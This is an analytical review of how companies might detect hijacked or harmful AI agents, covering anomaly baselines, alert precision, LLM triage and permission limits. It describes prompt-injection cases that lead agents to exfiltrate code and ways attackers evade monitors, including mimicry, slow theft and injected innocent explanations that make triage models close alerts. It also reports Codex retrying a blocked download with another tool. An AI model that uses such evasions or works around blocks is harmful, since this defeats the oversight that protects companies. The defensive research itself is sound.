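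New work is the best-measured change. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks in areas such as calendars, files and databases. The attacked sessions contained altered tool-call arguments, altered tool replies or both. One version of the detector used only metadata, meaning the names of the tools, the length of their replies and a numerical code for the arguments.

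Zavrak's main measure is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing achieves 0.5. The metadata detector scored 0.90 when the test sessions came from the same tasks as the training sessions, but only 0.64 when they came from other tasks, because it had largely learned which tools go with which task. A detector that also read the text of the arguments and replies fell less, from 0.99 to 0.89. A monitor that does well on familiar tasks could therefore do much worse when the agent receives a new one.

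Companies could, however, replace an outdated baseline much faster for agents than for staff. Before releasing an update, a company can run the new version on a set of recorded jobs and learn its normal behaviour in an afternoon, but it can't put an employee through a month of work in that time. Mehta puts the price of three runs of one of the question-answering tasks at 3 to 15 cents, so 30 runs of each of 100 such tasks would cost between $30 and $150. Longer jobs would cost more, and the test would help only as far as the recorded jobs resembled the live ones.

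### Identities with little history

If a defender can't link an agent's short-lived credentials, each one provides only a short history, so the defender needs a higher alarm threshold to keep false alarms rare. For an hourly measurement that follows a bell curve, a long history lets the defender set the threshold at three standard deviations above the mean, which ordinary values exceed about once in 740 hours. With only 30 hours of records, the mean and standard deviation are uncertain, so the threshold must be about 3.3 standard deviations to keep false alarms that rare. With three hours of records, it must be about 22. For a service account that has read about 100 files an hour, with an observed standard deviation of 5, having only three hours of records would raise the limit from 115 to about 210 files an hour.

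Surprise scores have a similar weakness. An action that has never occurred has an estimated probability of zero, which gives an infinite score, so software usually adds a small amount to every count. If it adds one, and an agent with six tools has made 994 calls without using its email tool, the first email scores about 10 bits. After only four calls, the same email would score 3.3 bits, little more than the 2.6 bits it would score if all six tools were equally likely.

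A short session can give a detector little evidence to work with. Zavrak's second dataset consists of 999 sessions, typically with two or three tool calls each. The best detector scored 0.78 on these, compared with 0.975 on the longer sessions from unfamiliar tasks. The short sessions also involved 2,084 different tools and subtler attacks, so length explains only part of the difference.

None of these experiments measured how much less companies detect when they have neither a registry that links credentials nor a baseline shared by many identities.

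### Detectors trained on agents' actions

Zavrak's detectors learn from attacks as well as normal sessions, so strictly speaking they don't use a baseline. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to using one, because it describes a system that builds its profile from normal runs alone.

One study recorded two agents, one that asked patients about their symptoms and chose a hospital department, and another that filed purchase requests for a car manufacturer. From each agent's normal runs, a detection system works out which tools come before others and which can be used in either order. A patient with an injured ankle and anxiety might normally be sent to orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, so the system cuts each run into shorter paths, one for each department. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each path occurs, for example that knee or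 arm pain leads to orthopaedics. The system flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar path, or a familiar path under the wrong conditions.

Detection depended heavily on cutting the runs into paths. Without this step, the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one measure where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.97 to 0.76 with one language model and from 0.95 to 0.50 with another. Whole runs varied too much to summarise, but parts of them recurred.

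The table shows the best-ranked detector on each of Zavrak's data sets and Liu and colleagues' results with the model DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues don't state the share of normal runs they wrongly flagged. The table's percentages for that share assume a test with 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, which fits their other figures.

| Detector and data | Attacks or anomalies caught | Normal runs flagged | Tested on unseen tasks | Tested on adaptive attackers |
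|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, 80 mixed tasks | 93% | 7% | Yes | No |
| Zavrak, short sessions | 61% | 21% | Not separately | No |
| Liu and colleagues, hospital agent | 96% | About 3% | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues, purchasing agent | 93% | About 7% | No | No |

Zavrak's result on mixed tasks may overstate how well the detector works. Eight models produced the normal sessions, but every attacked session came from the same one of them, so a detector that reads the agent's text could partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak acknowledges this and had too few normal sessions from that model to rule it out. The detector can also only classify complete sessions, so it is a tool for auditing them afterwards.

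Liu and colleagues' results depend heavily on the language model that writes and checks the rules. With a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, the hospital detector still caught 93 per cent of the anomalies but, by the same calculation, flagged about 36 per cent of normal runs. The researchers also made the anomalies themselves. In a separate exercise, a company's own testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, and the system caught 132 of 140 tampered sequences. That agent always worked through the same five stages, and some of the attacks only reversed the last two.

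Another weakness of the design is that new runs can add accepted relationships between tools to the profile but can't remove old ones. This suits a fixed workflow, but if the agent's job changes, the profile will still accept patterns of tool use that the agent should have dropped, and an attacker could exploit them.

Other methods have worked poorly. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first averaged the steps of each run into a single numerical summary and looked for outliers. The F1 score stayed below 0.70 because a few bad steps barely changed the average. Zavrak trained a detector on normal sessions before training it on labelled attacks. This did not reliably help, and with a tenth of the labels the detector scored 0.69, compared with 0.80 for one trained without the first step. Zavrak also cites an earlier detector, trained on about 35,000 synthetic records, that flagged two thirds of benign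 data.

### Narrow jobs and shared baselines

Some researchers think an agent's behaviour should be easier to learn than a person's. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents work to programmed objectives and constraints, which makes them "more predictable in some respects", though also capable of more sophisticated evasion. The paper gives no data for this, but the argument is plausible for an agent with a narrow job. An invoice-processing agent doesn't change departments, browse the news at lunch or stay late at the end of the financial year, as an employee might.

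The experiments support part of it. Yagubyan's clear tasks produced steadier behaviour than the vague ones, and the detector that Liu and colleagues built worked well on two agents with tightly defined jobs. For the hospital agent, half of the 300 anomalies followed a familiar sequence of tools but had the wrong content, such as sending a patient with a sore foot to the ear, nose and throat department. The detector caught 148 of those 150. Such anomalies were much harder to detect in Zavrak's mixed tasks, where one detector caught 21 of the 57 attacks that changed only the arguments. A different file path looks suspicious when an agent always opens the same few files, but not when it routinely opens files across the whole disk.

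These studies don't show that a narrow agent is more regular than a person, because none of them included people. A clerk who approves invoices all day may also be very regular. And companies often buy agents for work that nobody can specify so tightly.

If individual agents are too erratic or short-lived for a company to learn a baseline for each one, it could learn one for a broader category instead. The usual candidates are the role, the task and the resource.

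A baseline for a role pools data from agents that do similar work, so a new agent has a history from its first minute. Pooling also adds the differences between agents to the variation within each. Suppose each agent's reads per hour have a standard deviation of 5, and the agents' averages have a standard deviation of 20 around a group mean of 100. The pooled standard deviation is √(5² + 20²), or about 20.6, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean rises from 115 to 162. Pooling is worthwhile if the agents are very similar, as copies of one agent with the same instructions are.

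Using a separate baseline for each task removes some of the variation that comes from doing different work. *Trajectory Guard* offers some support for this, since comparing each run with its task description raised the F1 score to about 0.82. But this version was brittle when the format of the records changed. The monitor also has to get the task label from a trustworthy source. If the label comes from the agent's own account of its work, a prompt injection that changes the agent's behaviour may also change the label. Zavrak's results on unseen tasks suggest that much of what a detector learns about one task will not carry over to another.

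Baselines of how each resource is used look more promising for short-lived identities. A company could learn, for example, which accounts normally read its payroll database, how often, and how much they read. Because that history is tied to the database, it remains when an agent's credential expires. Agents' choice of tools is also fairly stable, which favours this approach. The alert that led OpenAI to its agents in July was similar, since it concerned unusual requests about accounts and permissions.

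A baseline of the resources an agent normally uses cannot detect an attack that stays within them. Zavrak's attacks mostly changed the tools' inputs and outputs, and a detector given only metadata did little better than chance on new tasks. Yagubyan found that arguments vary far more than the choice of tools. Together, the two studies suggest that an agent's choice of tools is easier to learn but may reveal little about some attacks, while the arguments that would reveal them change most from run to run. A resource baseline may be enough to detect an attack that has to reach an unfamiliar server.

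### Doubts older than agents

Anomaly detection had a poor reputation long before language models could run commands. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why network operators used so few of the many anomaly detectors researchers had built. They argued that machine learning is good at finding more examples of what is already in its training data. A spam filter learns from millions of spam messages, but an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks without similar examples to learn from. They also pointed out that network traffic varies enormously even without an attack, that good test data are scarce, and that an operator who learns that something is unusual still doesn't know what it means.

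Agents make normal behaviour more variable, and data for learning it is again scarce. *TrajAD* (2026) reports a lack of data sets that contrast normal and anomalous agent runs, and finds that general-purpose models struggle to tell the two apart.

Attackers can also imitate normal behaviour. Wagner and Soto showed this for system calls in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002). An attacker who knows which sequences of calls the detector accepts can pad an attack with harmless calls until the sequence looks normal. This was easier when the detector ignored the calls' arguments, because the attacker could make an expected call with an argument that stopped it from having any effect.

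An attacker who hijacks an agent gets some of the imitation of its normal behaviour without extra work. The attacker only has to describe a goal that the agent can reach with its usual tools, and the agent will pursue it in its usual style. The attackers behind the 36 altered-argument attacks that Zavrak's detector missed weren't trying to evade it. An attacker who was trying could test different wordings against a copy of the agent and keep those that produced the most ordinary records.

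A thief can also mimic normal behaviour by stealing slowly. In the worked example, a thief who makes the agent read 30 extra files every hour adds only 0.5 to its hourly score. Over 100 hours the thief takes 3,000 files. If the hours vary independently, the standard deviation of the agent's total over that time is 600 files, so the theft adds 5 to the score for the whole period and a monitor that keeps a running total would catch it. But many products continually update their baselines to keep up with legitimate change. If the updates include the stolen reads, the theft gradually becomes part of the baseline.

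Practitioners disagree about whether baselines are worth the effort. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. An AI security engineer with detection experience said that people had tried for years to flag abnormal server and browser behaviour automatically, but "we never really succeeded at that". The engineer said that hand-written signatures for known threats had worked better. Three other interviewees, asked about behavioural signs of rogue AI, leaned towards anomaly detection. One of them considered it the best available way to find previously unseen threats, but warned that an advanced AI could blend in. All three distrusted timing as a primary sign because an agent could copy human hours or might naturally keep to them.

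One engineer's recollection is weak evidence about detection in general, and the other three were talking about a kind of attack with no confirmed cases. Their opinions are also compatible, since a baseline of normal behaviour could be the most promising way to detect unknown attacks and still be worse than signatures at detecting known ones.

Fixed rules and statistical baselines can both miss most suspicious logins even when no agent is involved, so a poor result with agents doesn't by itself prove that agents are the problem. *From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) tested two widely used products on 75 login scenarios, some normal and some suspicious. Wazuh, which used fixed rules, missed 69 per cent of the suspicious scenarios. OpenSearch, which used a statistical baseline, missed 75 per cent, although the published figures imply that it flagged none of the normal ones. A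 small language model missed only 12 per cent, but it had a good deal of help from a written description of each scenario and a list of behaviours to look for. The scenarios were few, and the researchers designed them.

### A comparison that would settle it

The missing experiment would compare agents with the people and programs they replace. Researchers could record the same telemetry while clerks, a conventional program and an agent each do the same job, such as processing invoices, for several months. They would learn baselines from the first part of the record and test them on the rest, which should include new suppliers, new kinds of request, a rewritten prompt and a change of model. For the agent, they would repeat the test using credentials that last ten minutes, with and without a registry that links those credentials.

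The researchers would then insert the same thefts into all three records. Some attackers would know nothing about the monitoring, while others would know the features and thresholds and have time to practise. Every method would be allowed the same number of false alarms, say one per worker per month, because a method that flagged everything would catch every theft. The researchers would count the thefts caught using baselines for individuals, roles, tasks and resources, and compare each count with the number caught by rules that experienced analysts had written for the same job.

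If the baselines caught about as many thefts by agents as by clerks, security teams could treat agents as another kind of erratic user. If they caught far fewer by agents, but baselines for tasks or resources closed the gap, companies had been modelling the wrong thing. If the gap remained only after updates, the remedy would be to rehearse each new version before release. If analysts' rules beat every baseline for clerks, programs and agents, the engineer's complaint would be right, and agents' unpredictability would have little to do with the baselines' poor performance.

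## Whether an alert can separate harmful agents from useful ones

Baselines and behaviour rules both produce alerts. How likely an alert is to point to real harm depends on how good the detector is and how rare harm is.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Let *p* be the share of events that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful events that raise an alarm, and *f* the share of harmless events that do. Bayes' rule gives the alert precision:

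P(harmful | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a company records a million events a day, of which ten are harmful. Its rules catch 90 per cent of the harmful events and raise alarms on 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. That makes, on average, nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, so precision, the share of alarms that are real, is about 0.9 per cent. Catching all ten harmful events would raise it only to about 1 per cent. For half the alarms to be real, the rules could fire on only about nine harmless events in a million.

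Now suppose that 200,000 of the harmless events come from AI agents, and that these events trigger the rules 1 per cent of the time. The agents cause 2,000 false alarms and everything else causes about 800, so precision falls to about 0.3 per cent, even though the rules and the amount of harm haven't changed. If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, the daily work grows from about 10 eight-hour shifts to 29.

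Some of that extra work may come from repeated alarms. If each agent session that triggers a rule does so 40 times, the 2,000 alarms come from 50 sessions, and an analyst can review each session as a whole. Alarm counts therefore mean little unless the publisher says whether it counted events, sessions or machines.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about a small network with a couple of dozen users, a million audit records a day and two intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless record in 100,000. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive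 Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) says that the problem remains and that people still have no clear idea how low the false alarm rate has to be.

Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more audit data without a matching rise in attacks. Agents that take many steps to answer one request add to that data. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the network of a very large technology company and allowed each detection method ten false alarms a day. With ten times as many people and ten times the traffic, one combination of methods found 32 per cent of attacks under the same limit, down from 62 per cent.

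### What false alarms do to analysts

Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people no longer trust an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centers (SOCs) and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The samples were small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts.

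The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two things. In a false alarm, no security event took place. In what analysts call a benign trigger, the rule correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but that activity was legitimate in the organisation. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. A more carefully written rule can prevent a false alarm, but handling a benign trigger requires someone to know what the organisation allows. If a coding agent reads stored passwords because its user asked it to test a website, the resulting alert is a benign trigger.

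Alahmadi and colleagues warn that a constant stream of such alarms can desensitise analysts, citing the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. Target's new malware detector caught the malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which ignored it. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched this feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most SOCs avoid automatic action because experience with false positives has led them to expect it to disrupt the business.

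### Which rules useful agents trip

*When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, counts how often useful agents triggered the company's rules. It covers AI coding agents, and programs they started, on Windows computers over seven days in June 2026, and measures each category by the number of different machines affected. Among rules that block an action, credential access made up 56.2 per cent of hits and execution, which means running commands or programs, 28.8 per cent. Among silent rules, which record an action without stopping it, evasion made up 38.5 per cent of hits and command and control 34 per cent.

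Some of the credential hits involved GStack, a pack of add-on skills for coding agents. Its browser automation skill runs a PowerShell command that decrypts protected browser data. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but thinks the rule should still block it. In another case, a user had started Claude Code with a setting that skips permission requests. The agent closed the browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the credentials saved in Windows. Sophos writes that the listing alone would be enough to get an analyst on a call.

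In the most awkward example, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's official website using certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates that attackers also use to fetch files. A rule blocked the download. Codex tried again a second later with a different output path, and ten minutes after that it tried several more variations. It then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows download tool, and a second rule blocked it. Sophos says that changing tools in this way used to separate "an active adversary from a dumb script". Here it shows only that whatever was running the commands could adapt. Because Codex kept retrying after it was blocked, one harmless installation triggered the two rules at least four times in total.

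These figures come from one vendor, one operating system and one week. They show the mix of rules that agents tripped, but Sophos doesn't say how many machines were involved or how much work the agents did. The shares would be the same whether agents tripped a rule in every second session or every thousandth, so they can't replace the 1 per cent assumed in the worked example. Sophos calls the data a first pass and says the change in what normal activity looks like is "not large yet".

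Sophos also did not establish the purpose of every action. The coding agent Cursor tried to place a script in the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup. The script's name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos could not confirm its purpose without its contents. Anyone calculating precision has to decide how to count such a case.

### Programs that behave identically

Better rules about behaviour may not solve this problem. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied how a company might find agents that employees run on their computers without approval. They describe a running program *a* by its behaviour β(*a*), such as the programs it starts and the timing of its connections, and its identity ι(*a*), which includes the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if

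β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*).

A detector that uses only β must classify both programs the same way. If one is an agent and the other is an ordinary script, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script.

Canale and Soulis built three such pairs. In one pair, both programs ran the same Python script, which kept a web connection open and sent harmless commands to a shell. The agent version contacted Anthropic's API, and its twin contacted the public index of Python packages. The full test had 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, including the three twins. Canale and Soulis ran it five times on one Windows laptop.

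They compared two behaviour rules with Agent Detector, their own open-source program. One rule flags any interpreter, such as Python, that has an encrypted web connection and has started a shell. The other applies the same test to every program. Agent Detector checks whether a program runs commands and whether the remote service it connects to is a known AI provider, using providers' published addresses and the computer's recent domain lookups to identify the service.

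| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Any-program rule | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software package installation.

The results in the table overstate Agent Detector's reliability, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They corrected Agent Detector after seeing errors in earlier runs of the same test, and it still detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. It also scanned each agent within seconds of its start, whereas a company would scan once an hour. When the researchers scanned at random moments for an agent that connected only intermittently, Agent Detector found it 15 times out of 40. It missed an agent that reached its model through an unknown relay and another that ran for only five seconds.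 It raised no false alarms on nine harmless workloads, but with so small a sample, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about a third.

Canale and Soulis argue that the important fact about an unsanctioned agent is whether the company authorised it, which is "a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour". Two employees might run identical copies of a coding agent, one with approval and one without, and the difference would exist only in the company's records. An analyst with a reliable list of approved agents can look up whether an agent is authorised.

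An analyst cannot tell from the approved list whether an agent is doing harm. Canale and Soulis expect that most people who run unapproved agents mean well, and an approved agent can be hijacked. A hijacked agent keeps the same software, account and model provider, so its identity does not reveal the hijacking, and it may behave much as usual. More detailed telemetry might reveal a difference. Canale and Soulis accept that the time between a model's reply and the next command could distinguish agents from scripts, but they did not test this.

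### Harm through permitted actions

A successful hijacking may not produce an alert. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes Mandiant's test of an AI assistant that managed a client's code repositories. The testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, the code-hosting service. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them there. GitHub was on the list of approved domains, and copying and uploading code was the assistant's job.

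Silent harm of this kind makes alert statistics misleading. In the worked example with agents, suppose five of the ten harmful events are permitted actions that no rule covers. The rules would then catch an average of 4.5 harmful events a day instead of nine, which would halve both detection and precision. Analysts would receive about 2,804 alarms a day instead of 2,809, so they could not tell from their queue that the rules failed to cover half the harmful events.

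In the GitHub case, the code went to an approved domain, but the account that received it did not belong to the company. If the telemetry recorded the account, a rule that compared accounts rather than domains could have separated this upload from an ordinary one, because the company can list its own accounts. The rule would not help if a hijacked assistant put a secret into a public comment on one of the company's own repositories, where employees also post legitimately.

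Some harmful sequences of permitted actions are easier to notice. Help Net Security also reports that an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. Each call was allowed, but a simple limit on the number of calls would have raised an alarm. The same limit could miss an attacker who copies a repository once, because that takes far fewer calls.

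### The cost of exempting agents

The simplest way to reduce the alarms is to exempt approved agents from the rules. In the worked example, this removes the 2,000 false alarms the agents cause. But if three of the ten harmful events came from approved agents that had been hijacked, the rules would miss all three, and the share of harmful events they catch would fall from 90 to 63 per cent. Precision would still rise from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, and the queue would shrink by more than two thirds, so a manager who judged the change by the queue would consider it a success.

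Attackers could also exploit the exemption. If it depends on a program's name, they can rename a file to qualify. In Canale and Soulis's tests, the interpreter rule relied on a list of names and missed a copy of the Node.js runtime renamed as an updater. Checking the publisher's digital signature would prevent this, but many agents run inside legitimately signed programs such as Node.js or a code editor, and the signature doesn't show what the program is doing for the agent.

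Canale's simulation suggests what narrower exceptions can achieve. A set of conventional correlation rules found 69 per cent of attacks but raised 4,310 false alarms a day. In another version, software learned which rules harmless activity regularly triggered on which accounts and machines, and suppressed alerts for those combinations. False alarms fell to 62 a day, and the rules still found 60 per cent of attacks. That is a very good trade-off if future attacks resemble those the rules were written to catch. On ten types of attack that Canale added after tuning, the rules with these exceptions found only 22 per cent, compared with 85 per cent of the original types. The exceptions may not explain all of that gap, since nobody had written rules for the new attacks either.

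Elastic would still apply its rules on outcomes such as credential access to approved agents. It limits exceptions to noisy steps, such as repeated package installations, and these exceptions would take into account which program started the step and what the machine is for.

### Outcomes and context

In Sophos's telemetry, credential access is the largest category of rules that useful coding agents trip, which is a challenge for Elastic's approach. Dangerous outcomes can also be common in legitimate work, so a company that silences alerts for package installations but keeps its credential rules may still find that most of its remaining alerts come from agents doing what their users asked.

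Sophos argues that some rules should keep firing because the action is risky whoever starts it. An agent that decrypts browser passwords may expose them to the next malicious web page it reads, even if nobody is attacking it yet. If the company counts that exposure as harm, the alert is correct and precision rises without any change to the detector. Counting it this way is reasonable as long as somebody acts on the alert. If a widely used skill decrypts passwords on hundreds of machines, one decision to remove it could end all of those alerts. Otherwise analysts will keep seeing the same alerts, now counted as correct.

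Context can help with the alerts that remain. Bayes' rule has a convenient form for combining signals:

odds of harm after two signals = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*₁/*f*₁ × *d*₂/*f*₂.

For the agents in the worked example, if a rule fires on 90 per cent of harmful events and 1 per cent of harmless ones, an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 90. If one event in 100,000 is harmful, a single alarm raises the probability of harm to about 0.09 per cent, and a second, independent and equally accurate alarm raises it to about 7.5 per cent.

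The alarms that an agent sets off are often not independent. An agent that tests a website may read browser data and contact an unfamiliar server as part of the same task. If half of the harmless agents that trip the first rule also trip the second, the second alarm multiplies the odds of harm by only 1.8, and the probability of harm stays below 0.2 per cent. Knowing the agent's task would help the analyst more than a second alarm. An agent told to test a login page has a reason to read browser credentials, but one told to summarise a report does not. As with task baselines, the record of the task must not come from the agent.

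Identity records also helped in simulation. When Canale let suspicion spread between linked accounts, devices and services, the share of cross-system attacks found rose from 62 to 81 per cent, with the same signals and the same allowance of ten false alarms a day. When Canale removed the inventory linking people to their devices, a related method raised 64 per cent more false alarms. The simulated company had unusually complete records, and the harmless activity that resembled attacks included backups and software launches rather than AI agents. On a real set of login records with no identity tables, Canale's methods found the testers' activity within the allowance only once. Many companies may be closer to that situation. Paul Reid of AttackIQ told IT Brew that many organisations lack the telemetry and tools to see how data moves through their systems.

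### Triage by language models

A language model can do much of an analyst's triage work by reading an alert, looking up the surrounding records and judging whether the activity makes sense. Hugging Face credits such software with finding the July intrusion. Controlled tests also show how many attacks a model may dismiss.

Canale gave alerts from a simulated network to two of Google's Gemini models, which could close any alert they judged benign. The network had suffered 73 attacks, and earlier detection stages had caught 39 of them.

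| Triage | Attacks still visible to analysts | Alert precision | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 57% | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 30% | 88% | 2.7 |
| Flash-lite with fixed limits | 38% | 80% | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 37% | 88% | 3.3 |

The models removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks. Fixed limits allowed flash-lite to close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the earlier stages had scored the alert's risk below 0.9. These limits kept at least one alert open for six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite would otherwise have dismissed.

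In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found similar mistakes when models had to search for the evidence themselves. They replayed four days of recorded telemetry and gave each system 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. They tested five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, and every one missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. The models often took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong, when they might only have searched for the wrong thing. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

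The researchers then designed a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third judges between them and demands stronger evidence before closing an alert. On the same alerts, this system missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts. By those figures, about 95 per cent of the alerts it sent to analysts were attack alerts.

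Attacks produced nearly one in five alerts in the test, but they would probably make up a much smaller share of a real queue. Tsegai and colleagues' figures imply that the system wrongly escalated about 1.1 per cent of benign alerts. At that rate, if one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, precision would fall from 95 to about 8 per cent. The test was also easier than its size suggests. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have beaten the new system. The benign alerts came mostly from routine activity such as email logins. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well a model separates a hijacked coding agent from a useful one.

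Attackers can also write some of what the triage model reads, because telemetry includes command lines, file paths and written justifications that an intruder may control. Canale found that inserting direct orders to treat an alert as benign almost never worked, but plausible innocent explanations worked better. Canale also let an automated attacker see the model's verdict and try again. The attacker got flash-lite to close 22 per cent of attacks at the first attempt and 56 per cent within eight, excluding those the model dismissed unprompted. Gemini 4 closed 17 per cent after one attempt and no more after three further tries. Telling a model to treat telemetry as data and ignore any instructions in it does not protect it from false data. A human analyst might believe the same explanation, but could check it by phoning the person it names.

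According to Help Net Security, Mandiant reports that a criminal group it calls UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and security scanners based on language models. Mandiant linked the group to incidents it handled in March 2026. The report gives no success rate for the injections. A scanner that checks code does a different job from a model that sorts alerts, but both process material written by the attackers they are meant to detect.

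Canale's best results came from a design that gave the model less authority. The most severe signals and every alert with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close only the rest. Across three simulated networks, 102 of the 127 detected attacks went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new networks, Gemini 4 dismissed four attacks. The design relies on earlier stages to give harmful activity a high score, which they may not do when a hijacked agent uses only its ordinary permissions.

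### Measuring precision in real companies

Canale and Soulis propose running Agent Detector silently on employees' computers for a few weeks. That would show how common unsanctioned agents are and how often the detector is wrong about them, but not how many of the agents do harm.

Precision depends on three quantities, each of which researchers could measure differently. The false alarm rate *f* is the easiest to measure. Several companies could record each time a rule fires, whether a person, a conventional program or an agent triggered it, and how many hours each agent worked. Analysts would investigate a random sample of these alarms and classify each as a false alarm, a benign trigger, a risky but well-meant action or a real attack. Comparing similar teams before and after they adopted agents would show how many alarms the agents added and how many their users would have triggered anyway.

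To measure the detection rate *d*, authorised testers could hijack approved agents without telling the analysts. Some tests would make the agent do something unusual, while others would use only permitted actions, as Mandiant's testers did. Researchers could then compare outcome rules, added context and model triage, with the same number of alerts per analyst for each. They would have to count a planted attack as missed if the triage model closed the last alert about that attack.

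The share of events that are harmful, *p*, is the hardest to measure because real attacks are rare. At a precision of 0.3 per cent, analysts would have to investigate about 10,000 alerts to find 30 harmful events. Researchers could avoid some of this work by using their measured *d* and *f* to report precision for a range of plausible values of *p*.

Silent misuse would not appear in any sample of alerts. To look for it, reviewers would have to read complete records of agent sessions that raised no alarm, including the instructions, the documents the agent read and the details of its tool calls. Even if they read 3,000 such sessions and found no harm, the true rate of harmful sessions could still be as high as about one in 1,000.

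## Whether limiting agents can replace predicting them

The Australian Signals Directorate and others who want to restrict agents hope to prevent harm without having to recognise it.

A prediction estimates what an agent will probably do from what it or similar agents did before. For example, a baseline might support the claim that fewer than one action in 1,000 will fall outside the usual range, as long as the model, instructions and work stay the same. Under an enforced limit, the system carries out only the actions in a permitted set *S*, whatever sequence of actions the agent attempts. An update or a prompt injection can change what the agent attempts without changing *S*.

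This matters most when an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which attackers tried to hijack coding agents through material the agents read. The attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded within 100 attempts more than 99 per cent of the time, so some targets were evidently much harder than others. Even so, a company can't rely on a model merely because it resisted the first attempt. If the agent has no way to send data out, attempts to make it do so will fail however often the attacker tries.

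This assumes that the enforcement works. Narisetty and colleagues cite three requirements that J. P. Anderson set out in 1972 for a reference monitor, the component that checks each access against the rules. It must check every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough to verify. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) calls for a criterion that developers could check by mathematical proof and that would cover every behaviour of a worst-case language model. Such a proof holds only within a stated threat model, which defines what the attacker can do. It also can't establish that the actions in *S* are harmless, so somebody still has to judge that.

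### Limits on a repository agent

Suppose an agent maintains one of a software company's 200 code repositories. It reads bug reports, which anyone on the internet can submit, then edits the code, runs tests and proposes changes. One bug report contains a hidden instruction to send the company's code to an outsider.

The company gives the agent its own identity instead of letting it use a developer's account. The repository server can then apply rules to the agent that do not apply to the developer, though a separate identity blocks nothing by itself. The agencies warn that a trusted agent may still become a "confused deputy", meaning that someone with little access gets it to do things they could not do themselves. The server could prevent this by allowing each request only the access that both the agent and the requester have.

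Least privilege then limits the agent to the one repository it maintains, and short-lived credentials mean that each access token expires after, say, ten minutes. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the UK's NCSC also counts API keys, server login keys and open sessions as part of an agent's potential "blast radius", the damage it could do if something went wrong. An expiring token does little to limit that damage if the agent can also read a permanent login key.

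The NCSC advises companies to deny network connections by default where possible and to permit only those the task requires. They can do this with a list of approved destinations or with a service-aware proxy that inspects each request.

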